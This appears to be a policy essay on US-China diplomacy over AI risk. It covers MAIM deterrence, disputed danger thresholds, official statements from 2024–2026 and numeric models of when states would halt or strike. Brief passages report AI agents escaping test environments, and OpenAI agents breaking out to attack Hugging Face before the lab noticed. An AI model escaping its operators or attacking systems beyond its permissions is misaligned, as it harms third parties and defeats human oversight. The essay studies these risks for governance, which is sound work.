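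In *超越二元论*, Qi Haotian (2025) of Peking University sorts AI risks by their level and by how easily people can identify them. He associates easily identified risks with technical problems, and those that are hard to identify with complex interactions and indirect effects over a long time. He expects that when states perceive the level of risk differently, they will be uneven in their willingness to cooperate and in their safety measures, which makes friction more likely. Response levels should therefore work better for an escaped agent than for a slow handover of decisions to machines, which may produce no incident.

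The best reply to this objection is that a dispute over several levels can be smaller than a dispute over a single line. When there is only one line, A wants to continue and B wants a halt. If there are several levels, they might disagree only about whether to test a system jointly or to slow its training, and they could start joint testing while they argued about slowing down. An incident also leaves records that both sides can examine, whereas nobody has records from beyond the danger threshold.

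How much this helps depends on what the levels measure. Suppose the states agree to notify each other at a 1% risk of catastrophe, test jointly at 10% and halt at 30%. At 77.5, A's estimate requires a notification and B's requires a halt, so the states disagree as much as before. Levels tied to observable events avoid this problem, because the states choose the response in advance and later need only agree on what happened. Liu's response levels follow changes in risk, so his scheme would need a rule for turning events into levels before it could settle such a dispute.

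Building a shared vocabulary is slow. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* that Tsinghua University and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019. Each side has also published three reports on AI terms. This is progress, but it binds neither government, and a common definition of dangerous autonomy would help little if officials ignored it in a crisis.

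### Reassurance about domination

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM starts from a different reason for doing without a threshold. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so no single moment would give one state absolute dominance. Besides the promises not to attack each other's AI progress, Mazarr recommends:

- visible restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that rivals do not expect subjugation
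- better intelligence about foreign projects and about early signs of misuse or lost control
- enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind
- resilience across society, including stronger infrastructure and cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and work on alignment and control

He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium" and thinks it is closer to Cold War deterrence than MAIM is. He argues that the nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first futile, while MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent.

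If A is working inside the disputed zone, this strategy lets it continue with little fear of attack. B gets some protection against domination, and resilience might reduce the harm from an AI accident. If resilience cut B's expected loss in a catastrophe from 100 to 60, B would start to strike at 80.0 instead of 74.8.

But resilience helps only if people can recover. Mazarr describes losses of control as events in which models spontaneously cause harm. He thinks some could be profoundly dangerous, but he treats them as separate events in a long series, which implies an estimate of the danger much closer to A's than to B's. If B believes that one failure could be final, it has to adopt A's estimate before the strategy can reassure it. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that a state expecting sudden advantages might act in destabilising ways.

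Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine one part of the problem in more detail. They ask how the United States could show that it would not "trample" its rivals, meaning use AI dominance to threaten their survival. They find two difficulties with ordinary signals of good intent:

- **Power shift.** This is a severe form of the commitment problem, since incentives that restrain a state today may be trivial once AI has made it overwhelmingly powerful.
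- **Type shift.** Even a sincere government can change. Its officials leave, and those who stay may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

A public promise is an example of "tying hands", because breaking it would damage the country's reputation. The promise would be convincing only if that damage outweighed everything an aggressive America could gain from dominance. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries can retaliate later only if they are still able to.

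Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. These include writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models and using hardware to prevent AIs from having certain capabilities. They think that if the United States were certain to gain the new capabilities alone, a believable commitment would be hard to make and might depend on technical breakthroughs.

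Rivals are unlikely to be certain that decisive dominance is possible, that the United States is about to achieve it, and that the United States would use it to destroy them. Patell and Guest argue that a modest increase in confidence might then be enough to prevent a war.

The illustration supports this view up to a point. B starts to strike at 65.0 when it sees an even chance that A will dominate it. If assurances cut that chance to 20%, B waits until 72.4, which is most of the way to the 74.8 it would wait for if they removed the fear entirely.

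### What reassurance leaves out

No assurance about domination can move B's limit beyond 74.8, because A could lose control of its AI even if it sincerely promised never to use it against B. Reassurance may even bring the project closer to the catastrophe B fears. When B becomes less afraid of domination, its limit rises from 65.0, where it puts the risk of catastrophe at about 7%, to 72.4, where it puts the risk at 22%.

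A good reply is that fear of domination drives some of the racing. Patell and Guest mention in passing that governments afraid of being dominated might develop AI more recklessly to keep pace. If so, calming that fear also reduces the risk of losing control. Suppose A continues partly because it fears what B would do with a lead, and B's assurances halve A's gain from continuing, from 10 to 5. A's tolerance then falls from 10% to about 5%, and its stop line from 87.2 to 83.8.

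The change is useful, though small for a disputed zone 30 points wide. It also suggests that the assurances might need to go in the other direction. In Patell and Guest, a leading state reassures its anxious rivals, but inside the disputed zone the cautious state may have more to gain by convincing the confident one that it would not exploit a halt.

### Procedure as cover for racing

A government could report every incident, attend every meeting and join every exercise without slowing its AI development. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November 2026 that Washington and Beijing would exchange good practice in testing models before release and warn each other of serious incidents. He made no commitment to limit development, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*. A cautious state might reasonably conclude that such talks mainly provide time to keep racing. A's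 promise to halt in the earlier example is also no evidence of good faith, because A gives up nothing by making it.

The confident state, or the one that is behind, has suspicions too. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in September 2026 the state newspaper China Daily called American AI leaders' appeals to moderate development a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. Liu wants American companies to lead in disclosing information about risks because most of their advanced models are closed. Officials in Washington could easily see that as an attempt to learn American secrets.

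An earlier agreement shows how hard it is to tell whether procedure has restrained anyone. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial gain, and set up ways to share information and help with investigations. Recorded attacks by groups traced to China fell sharply. But Yang and Zhang note in *防止一场人工智能世界大战* that, according to analysts, the decline began before the agreement. It may also reflect a reorganisation of China's military and cyber agencies.

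B doesn't need to trust A's motives, however, if the procedure can stop a project and B can see whether it does. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. B could check whether such a requirement ever delayed a release. A pre-release requirement would still come too late for a system that escaped during training or internal use, so B would want similar requirements at those stages.

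The order in which B accepts these measures also matters. B risks little by joining an incident channel or agreeing on terms, because it can still threaten sabotage if A ignores a warning. A promise not to attack, of the kind Mazarr recommends, would give up that threat. A cautious state has good reason to withhold the promise until the procedure has stopped at least one project that its owner wanted to continue.

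## How far Washington and Beijing differ in public

All four views assume two rivals who disagree about where dangerous AI begins. Official exchanges since 2024 do show a gap between the United States and China, but the two governments have partly swapped sides. In 2024 American officials raised the danger of runaway AI and, by most accounts, Chinese officials dismissed it. By September 2026 Xi was calling for AI to stay under human control, while Trump was calling such fears a "hoax".

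### The Geneva talks and the nuclear accord

The exchanges go back to November 2023, when Xi and President Joe Biden met near San Francisco and agreed to start a dialogue on AI, according to a timeline from Fudan University. Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegates dismissed worries about runaway AI as, in the newspaper's words, "academic, almost theoretical", and turned the conversation to US export controls.

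Chinese state radio, as relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, gave a friendlier account. It described an in-depth, professional and constructive exchange about the technology's risks, and added that China had objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. Both accounts mention the restrictions but differ on how seriously the Chinese side took the risks.

The makeup of the delegations may explain some of this. A Brookings analysis calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that several Chinese technology and planning agencies also took part, but in a supporting role. Beijing seemed to treat the dialogue, like earlier climate talks, partly as a way to steady the wider relationship. Diplomats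 with that task might see runaway AI as a theoretical concern even if Chinese scientists did not, so the Geneva meeting is weak evidence about where China puts the danger threshold.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese were "not as AGI-pilled", meaning less convinced that AGI was coming and would transform everything. He thinks they saw loss of control as rather abstract and not very relevant to how AI was spreading through China. If he is right, they may just have thought that their own projects were nowhere near very powerful AI, without believing that such AI would be safe.

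Biden and Xi did reach an agreement in Lima in November 2024. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a narrower, shared affirmation that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which would still allow AI to help with early warning. Both governments could easily accept either version without agreeing on where dangerous AI begins, because even a mediocre AI could start a nuclear war by mistake.

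The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years without official talks while AI developed so quickly.

### Mythos and the return to talks

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about the model in both capitals prompted quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

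The alarm mainly concerned a tool that could break into banks, hospitals and government databases. Two governments can share that fear and still disagree about when an AI would escape its operators. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that leaders of Chinese laboratories had been complaining that they lacked the computing power to keep up. Falling behind was a separate worry, which they would have had even if everyone could control their own systems.

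The US-China AI dialogue started slowly. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the governments had announced few details. Officials then planned a session for September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected it to cover basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The week before the summit, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said the session now looked "entirely unlikely" (Los Angeles Times, *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*).

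Bessent did raise an alert system with Chinese officials the following weekend, during talks on trade and summit preparations. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026) reports that the American proposal covered AI incidents that could affect national security.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI was "always under human control". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes both men. According to Xinhua, Xi also proposed working together against misuse, and Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

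Each government described the other as closer to its own view than the other's statements suggest. Trump presented Xi as content to leave things alone, and Beijing presented Trump as a partner in managing a technology on which humanity's future depended.

Both governments then published the results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the White House text, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) quotes the Chinese one. The two texts match closely except in their vocabulary.

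| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |

The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but continued to use its own wording.

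Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, including today's chatbots, but in the debate over MAIM the term refers only to a future AI far beyond today's. If the two governments ever agreed to limit "SI", one might think the limit applied to systems already in use while the other thought it applied only to future systems.

The governments have not published a definition of the incidents that would activate the channel. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. Bessent suggested that future discussions could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents could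 include deliberate attacks using AI, as well as accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research.

A confident government and a worried one could interpret a laboratory accident as differently as they could the Hugging Face attack, and they may not hear about it at all. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents. China has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack the technical skill to judge the most advanced models.

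### What came of the November round

In his 10 November speech, Bessent said the exchanges of good practice would extend to "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

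The public results came from the presidents and from Bessent. Xi repeated his call for human control and asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both sides thought at least minimal limits would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026).

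Bessent was more specific, saying the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would go further than the Lima agreement because it would also cover conventional forces. But neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. The understanding also doesn't cover an AI that escapes its operators during training.

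These statements do not make clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November or announce that the incident channel has opened. Chinese officials promised more cooperation on AI, but the summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

### What each side accuses the other of

In September a researcher's warning set off a public argument about AI safety in the United States, and both Washington and Beijing treated the alarm as a weapon in their rivalry. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to the Los Angeles Times. The charge was odd, because Trump was resisting calls to slow down at the time. He made a similar charge himself, writing that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data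 centres and that only China was happy about it.

American officials also doubt that an agreement could be "credibly enforced or verified", in the newspaper's words. China says it is concentrating on applying AI across its economy, not on reaching AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described a suspicion in the United States that this policy is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Most insiders believe the policy is genuine, according to the Los Angeles Times. Remler, however, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI and thinks it is not trailing by choice.

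Suspicion of theft makes this worse. In April a White House office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", which means training cheaper models to reproduce the abilities of American ones. It did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the campaigns.

Sullivan says that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". This is an American's account of Chinese thinking, but American conduct makes it believable. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Chow reports that in July the former US export control attaché Jeannette Chu had recommended AI talks partly because they would help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese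 official who read that would have good reason to send diplomats rather than engineers to the next meeting.

### What kind of disagreement this is

The table sorts the public statements and events by threshold, position, confidence and tolerance. For each, it gives the most plausible reading and another that would also fit.

| Statement or event | Most plausible reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
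| Chinese delegates treat runaway AI as theoretical, 2024 | Position: Chinese projects are far from danger | Threshold: control lasts much longer than Americans think |
| Lima accord, 2024 | No disagreement | Agreement on a principle that costs little |
| Alarm over Mythos, 2026 | Position: AI is closer to dangerous misuse | Fear of falling behind |
| Trump calls AI dangers a "hoax" | Threshold: very high, with great confidence | He expects a slowdown to help China |
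| Trump says "Whoever wins SI wins" | Tolerance: winning justifies more risk | Fear of domination |
| Xi calls for human control | Compatible with any threshold | A polite way to slow the leader |
| Americans suspect a hidden AGI programme | Position: China is further ahead than it admits | General distrust |
| Americans doubt verification | Position: outsiders could not check it | A reason to avoid any limit |
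| "Fearmongering" and "trap" | Suspicion about motives | Threshold: the danger is exaggerated |

Calls for human control are the least useful evidence of where each state thinks dangerous AI begins. In the running example, both states could sign a promise to keep AI under human control when its capability is at 77.5. State A would put the probability that AI was still under control at 99%, while State B would put it at 60%.

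Trump's remark about winning, which he repeated after Shenzhen according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), is better evidence of tolerance for risk. If State A thought catastrophe was only three times as bad as success was good, instead of nine times, its tolerance would rise from 10% to 25% and its stop line from 87.2 to 93.3. It would then go further into the range that B fears, even though its view of the technology had not changed.

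Bessent gave a different reason to keep going. He said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This resembles Tan's Saviour's Trap, racing because one trusts one's own AI more than a rival's, and it comes from a senior official rather than the head of a company. But Bessent was talking about hostile use, so his remark does not show that he thinks China is more likely to lose control of its AI.

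Officials in both countries say that AI is developing quickly, but they rarely say in public how confident they are about where it becomes dangerous, and they do not say how wide a range of thresholds they consider possible. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for the talks was to discuss how each country sees the risks. If officials did this seriously, they could learn how confident the other side is, which they have not learned from two years of speeches.

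On this evidence, distrust between the two governments is much better documented than any disagreement over where dangerous AI begins. Many of the sharpest statements are about motives or verification, and those concerns would make an agreement hard to reach even if both governments had the same estimate of where control would be lost.

### What public statements cannot show

Both governments have reasons to misstate how afraid they are, and China has reasons both to exaggerate and to understate its fear. Sounding alarmed could help it argue for a slowdown, which would help it catch up, but would also give the United States a better excuse for denying it advanced chips. Chinese officials might have played the danger down in 2024 and stressed it in 2026 without changing their minds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China really is growing more concerned about loss of control,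 and notes that Xi mentioned it in a prominent speech in July. He also says China seems more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind.

Trump has said openly that regulation would help China catch up. His dismissal of the danger may be sincere, but he would have a motive to dismiss it even if he were worried.

Such statements are weak evidence that a government is alarmed. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be alarmed or calm. Suppose also that an alarmed government would publicly call for human control 90% of the time, and a calm one that wanted to slow its rival would do so 75% of the time. Hearing the call should then raise the observer's estimate that the government is alarmed only from 50% to about 55%. Halting its own leading project would be stronger evidence. If an alarmed government would do that 40% of the time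 and a calm one 5%, the estimate should rise from 50% to about 89%.

Neither government has announced a halt of that kind. Beijing has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing their most advanced models, according to Delo, and over the summer the Trump administration came to support a loose federal framework for releases. These steps could cost companies money, so they are better evidence of concern than a speech. But limits on release don't restrict training, and they might be aimed more at cyberattacks than at loss of control.

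In September China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party rule, and a US official told the Los Angeles Times that it reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. Remler replied that even if Beijing feared an uncontrollable AI, it would be a "huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wanted a negotiated solution. The same week, China's foreign ministry was accusing Washington of fearmongering, so a rival trying to learn what China believed would have had to decide which statement to believe.

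## Whose estimate counts as the state's

The running illustration treats states A and B as if each were a single person. In practice, laboratory scientists, safety institutes and intelligence agencies estimate how near the danger is, while company boards, regulators and heads of government can stop a project. A head of government, or military or intelligence chiefs acting with that leader's authority, would have to order an attack on a rival's project. These people see different evidence and have different jobs, so whose estimate matters depends on the decision.

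### How several estimates become one decision

The political scientist Graham Allison described a bureaucratic politics model in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969). In this model, a government's action results from bargaining among officials with unequal power, and it may be something none of them intended. The officials' views tend to follow their posts.

Organisations also shape the options a leader thinks he has. In 1962 the Air Force told President Kennedy's advisers that an air strike was not certain to destroy every Soviet missile in Cuba, which counted against a strike. Civilian analysts later found that this estimate rested on a planning assumption that the missiles were mobile. A leader who asks how close a rival's AI is to the threshold will also get an answer that depends on the habits of whoever prepares it.

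A state's decision rules can matter as much as its officials' estimates. Suppose three officials in A put the threshold at 90, 100 and 110, and three in B put it at 70, 80 and 95, with the other numbers in the illustration unchanged.

| Who has to agree | A stops at | B strikes at |
|---|---|---|
| Any one official can act alone | 77.2 | 64.8 |
| The middle official decides | 87.2 | 74.8 |
| All three must agree | 97.2 | 89.8 |

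The danger is greatest when state A can stop its AI project only if all its decision-makers agree, while any one decision-maker in state B can order a strike. If instead any one decision-maker in A can stop the project and all of B's must agree to strike, A halts long before B would attack. The danger differs between these cases even though everyone's views about AI are the same.

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a "two-level game", in which a leader bargains with a foreign government and also with the people at home whose approval he needs. The "win-set" is the range of agreements those people would accept, and a deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

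At 77.5 in the illustration, A's leader would stop for a payment of 9, and B's leader would pay up to 40. But if A's leader needs the consent of officials who value success twice as highly as he does, they would want about 19. If B's leader needs the consent of a finance ministry that puts the risk of catastrophe at only 10%, the ministry would approve no more than 10. Both leaders want a deal, but no payment would be approved in both states.

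Putnam also noted that a small win-set can be an advantage, because a leader can ask for more by saying his own side would reject anything less. In a dispute about where dangerous AI begins, this gives each leader another reason to exaggerate how stubborn his officials are.

### American companies and the president

In September 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies sounded more worried than the president. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay that AI capabilities were outpacing safeguards. He proposed coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for slower frontier development the same weekend. Employees and policymakers were also increasingly discussing proposals to slow development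 or create ways to shut down powerful systems, according to Business Report's *US and China diverge on how best to manage AI’s growing risks*.

Trump replied that the only protection needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Los Angeles Times reported. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so it leaves most of the decision about when to stop with the companies. By November Trump was speaking in favour of minimal limits.

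The companies are alarmed, but they would not necessarily stop earlier than the government wants. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, told a forum that the United States had to stay in the lead because "You cannot do safety from second place." In the illustration, a laboratory that put the threshold at 94 but accepted a 25% risk would sound more alarmed than A's government and still stop at almost the same point, 87.3.

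Trump's officials disagreed about whether to negotiate with China at all, and official attitudes had already changed more than once. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but it had not seemed very interested. By May 2026, after Anthropic released Mythos, he thought that had "all changed". A rival that formed its view of Washington's threshold in early 2025 would have needed to revise it within about a year.

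In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. An analyst in Beijing could quote the commission to show that the United States is reckless, or Sanders to show that it is frightened, but neither quotation would establish what the president would do.

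### The spy chief's article

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The Los Angeles Times described it as a warning that "runaway AI capabilities could threaten Communist Party control", but Chen's text does not support that description.

He lists six risks, which the financial site JRJ reproduced in Chinese:

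- hostile forces using fake videos, generated text and automated accounts against China's political system
- faster and cheaper cyberattacks
- espionage and leaks of sensitive data
- foreign monopolies and export controls
- disruption of social governance
- changes in warfare

He comes closest to loss of control in discussing social governance, where he mentions opaque algorithms and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for automated decisions. The threat to the Party comes from people who misuse AI, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) also shows. Kyle Chan gave the example of a fake video in which Xi appears to make an announcement, in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026).

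Fear of foreign enemies armed with AI gives China a reason to build its own AI faster, whereas fear of losing control would give it a reason to slow down along with its rivals. Chen wants tighter supervision, early warning and new laws, but he also calls for more research on chips and other core technologies. In the opening of the article, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

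Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told Infobae that Beijing was approaching its talks with Washington as a rival and did not see AI safety as a shared humanitarian mission. His account fits the article much better than the idea that China's spy chief shares the fears of American AI researchers. The US official who told the Los Angeles Times that the article reflected private thinking in Xi's government may have had other evidence. But American officials who relied on the newspaper's description would think the two governments feared the same thing, when Chen had written about something else.

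### Other Chinese voices

On 1 September a less prominent official, Wang Lihong, did warn that an "extreme" risk of losing control of AI was emerging. Wang, deputy head of the internet regulator's cybersecurity coordination bureau, cited recent cases in which agents had escaped test environments and attacked real systems, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Chen's article appeared in the regulator's own magazine less than two weeks later.

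The day after Chen's article, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun made remarks about fearmongering that the Los Angeles Times took as an accusation against Washington. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) suggests that he was instead answering company executives. He spoke after the appeals by Amodei, Altman and Musk, and Amodei had argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security.

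These three officials may not disagree. Chen runs the security service and wrote about spies and hostile forces. Wang works on technical security and talked about systems that misbehave. Guo's job is to defend China's position abroad. Allison would expect their statements to reflect their jobs even if all three privately put the danger threshold at the same level. Business Standard found no sign that anyone had timed Chen's article to coincide with the American appeals, and he did not mention them.

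Translation makes the differences harder to interpret. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of loss of control for AI. The ordinary word, *shikong*, can mean that a machine fails to follow its rules or that people can no longer manage it. Wang's examples fit the first meaning, but an American reader might assume she meant an AI nobody could ever stop.

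Official language has changed little since October. People's Daily essays on 4 November and 1 December 2026 both quote Xi's July speech, in which he asked how people should live with machines that begin to think and called for AI to be safe and controllable. Officials can all use that phrase without having to say how capable a system can become before it stops being controllable.

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that defining AI risk has become an international competition, because states and companies promote accounts that suit their interests. She would treat this competition as a way of learning about an uncertain technology. That approach is plausible for scholars comparing definitions, but less so for an intelligence agency that has to decide within days whether a rival is bluffing.

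### When a laboratory gets there first

A private laboratory can cross a rival state's line for dangerous AI before its own government has considered whether the system is dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI did not know they had broken out until Hugging Face alerted it. A government can hardly be expected to have judged an event that the laboratory itself missed.

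The same could happen with AI research that runs without people. The newspaper reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are beginning to use their most advanced models to train the next generation. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, considers recursive self-improvement the most likely "point of no return". Under MAIM, a fully autonomous version of this work would alarm a rival most. Yet the laboratory would decide when to give its systems more autonomy, perhaps in small steps that no official reviewed.

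Suppose A's government reviews a laboratory twice a year, and the project is at 70 at one review and 77.5 at the next. B would start to strike at 74.8, so it might attack before anyone in A's government knew there was anything to discuss. B would believe it was attacking a reckless national project, while A's leader would see a foreign attack on a company that had broken no rule.

A government could reduce this danger by requiring laboratories to report before they pass levels that alarm a rival, even if the government itself thinks those levels are safe. It would need to know the rival's estimate but would not have to accept it. The requirement would be hard to defend politically, since a company could complain that a foreign government was setting its reporting rules.

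### Whether a divided state can make a believable threat

In the illustration, a greater than 30% chance of a strike is enough to stop A, so a threat could still deter A despite open disagreement. Such disagreement seems likely to weaken the threat, though, since the target can hope that the doubters will win.

At 77.5, B's three officials put the risk of catastrophe at 77%, 40% and 4%. The first two think a strike is justified and the third does not. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that one of the first two will make the decision, it stops, even though it considers B deeply divided. If A puts that chance at 25%, it continues, and B attacks if the second official is in charge.

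A divided state can therefore deter its rival, but the rival has to judge whose view will prevail as well as what the state's officials fear. Studying the state's scientists may not help, because a leader can overrule them. If most of B's experts agreed with the official who sees a 4% risk, A might read their papers and feel safe while B's leader prepared to strike. A leader could also ignore alarmed experts, so their warnings alone do not prove that an attack is coming.

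Some threats would be hard for anyone to believe because they contradict what the government making them has said in public. If Trump threatened to sabotage a Chinese project because people might lose control of it, Chinese officials could remind him that he had called such fears a "hoax". A threat based on fear of Chinese domination would fit his public statements much better. Beijing would have a similar problem if it condemned fear-mongering and then cited the danger of runaway AI to justify sabotage.

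Threats can also affect the debate inside the target state. Putnam observed that foreign pressure sometimes helps a domestic faction that already wants to change course, but is more likely to cause a backlash when it comes from an adversary. Trump was already claiming that only China welcomed opposition to AI. A Chinese threat would make it easier for him to dismiss American safety advocates, including those whose estimates were closest to China's.

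### What internal dissent tells a rival

Dissent is useful evidence when it is rare or when the dissenter stands to lose something by speaking out. American executives and employees often criticise their government's AI policy, so Beijing learns little about what Washington will do from another warning from a laboratory. It may learn more about the technology, although company heads also have commercial reasons to favour certain rules.

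In China, where officials have less freedom to contradict the government, an explicit warning from a senior security official would be stronger evidence of the government's view. Suppose an observer thinks the government is equally likely to be alarmed or calm about loss of control, and that an alarmed government would let the official warn about it 30% of the time and a calm one 5% of the time. A warning would then raise the observer's estimate that the government is alarmed from 50% to 86%. An article that left the subject out, as Chen's list of risks does, would lower it only to 42%.

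But an official who publishes in a state magazine is probably not dissenting, and neither Chen nor Wang named a dangerous Chinese project. The threats Chen named were mostly foreign. If a Chinese minister said publicly that a Chinese laboratory was close to losing control of its system, Washington would have much better evidence of Chinese alarm, because the admission would embarrass his government and could make a national champion lose its lead.

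## Whether experience brings the estimates together or pushes them up

Governments will revise their estimates of the danger threshold as AI develops. If a project passes a level that someone feared and people stay in control, the threshold must be higher than that level, so safe experience should push estimates up. A higher estimate doesn't make the next step safer, and two rivals may not revise their estimates by the same amount.

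### What a safe record shows

Suppose a government thinks the threshold for dangerous AI is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100 on a scale of progress. Its expected value is 50, and the first 10 points of progress carry a 10% risk of crossing it. The government's AI project then reaches 50 safely. The threshold must now lie between 50 and 100, so its expected value rises to 75. But the next 10 points cover a fifth of the remaining range, so they carry a 20% risk. The government therefore has good reason both to raise its estimate and to fear the next step more.

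The same thing happens to a government that doubts there is any threshold. In the table, such a government starts out 50% sure that people could keep control at every level, and it spreads the rest of its belief evenly, as before.

| Level reached safely | Belief that no threshold exists | Expected threshold, if there is one | Risk in the next 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 5% |
| 50 | 67% | 75 | 6.7% |
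| 80 | 83% | 90 | 8.3% |
| 90 | 91% | 95 | 9.1% |

At 90 the government has grown more optimistic and is 91% sure it has nothing to fear, but the next step is nearly twice as dangerous as the first.

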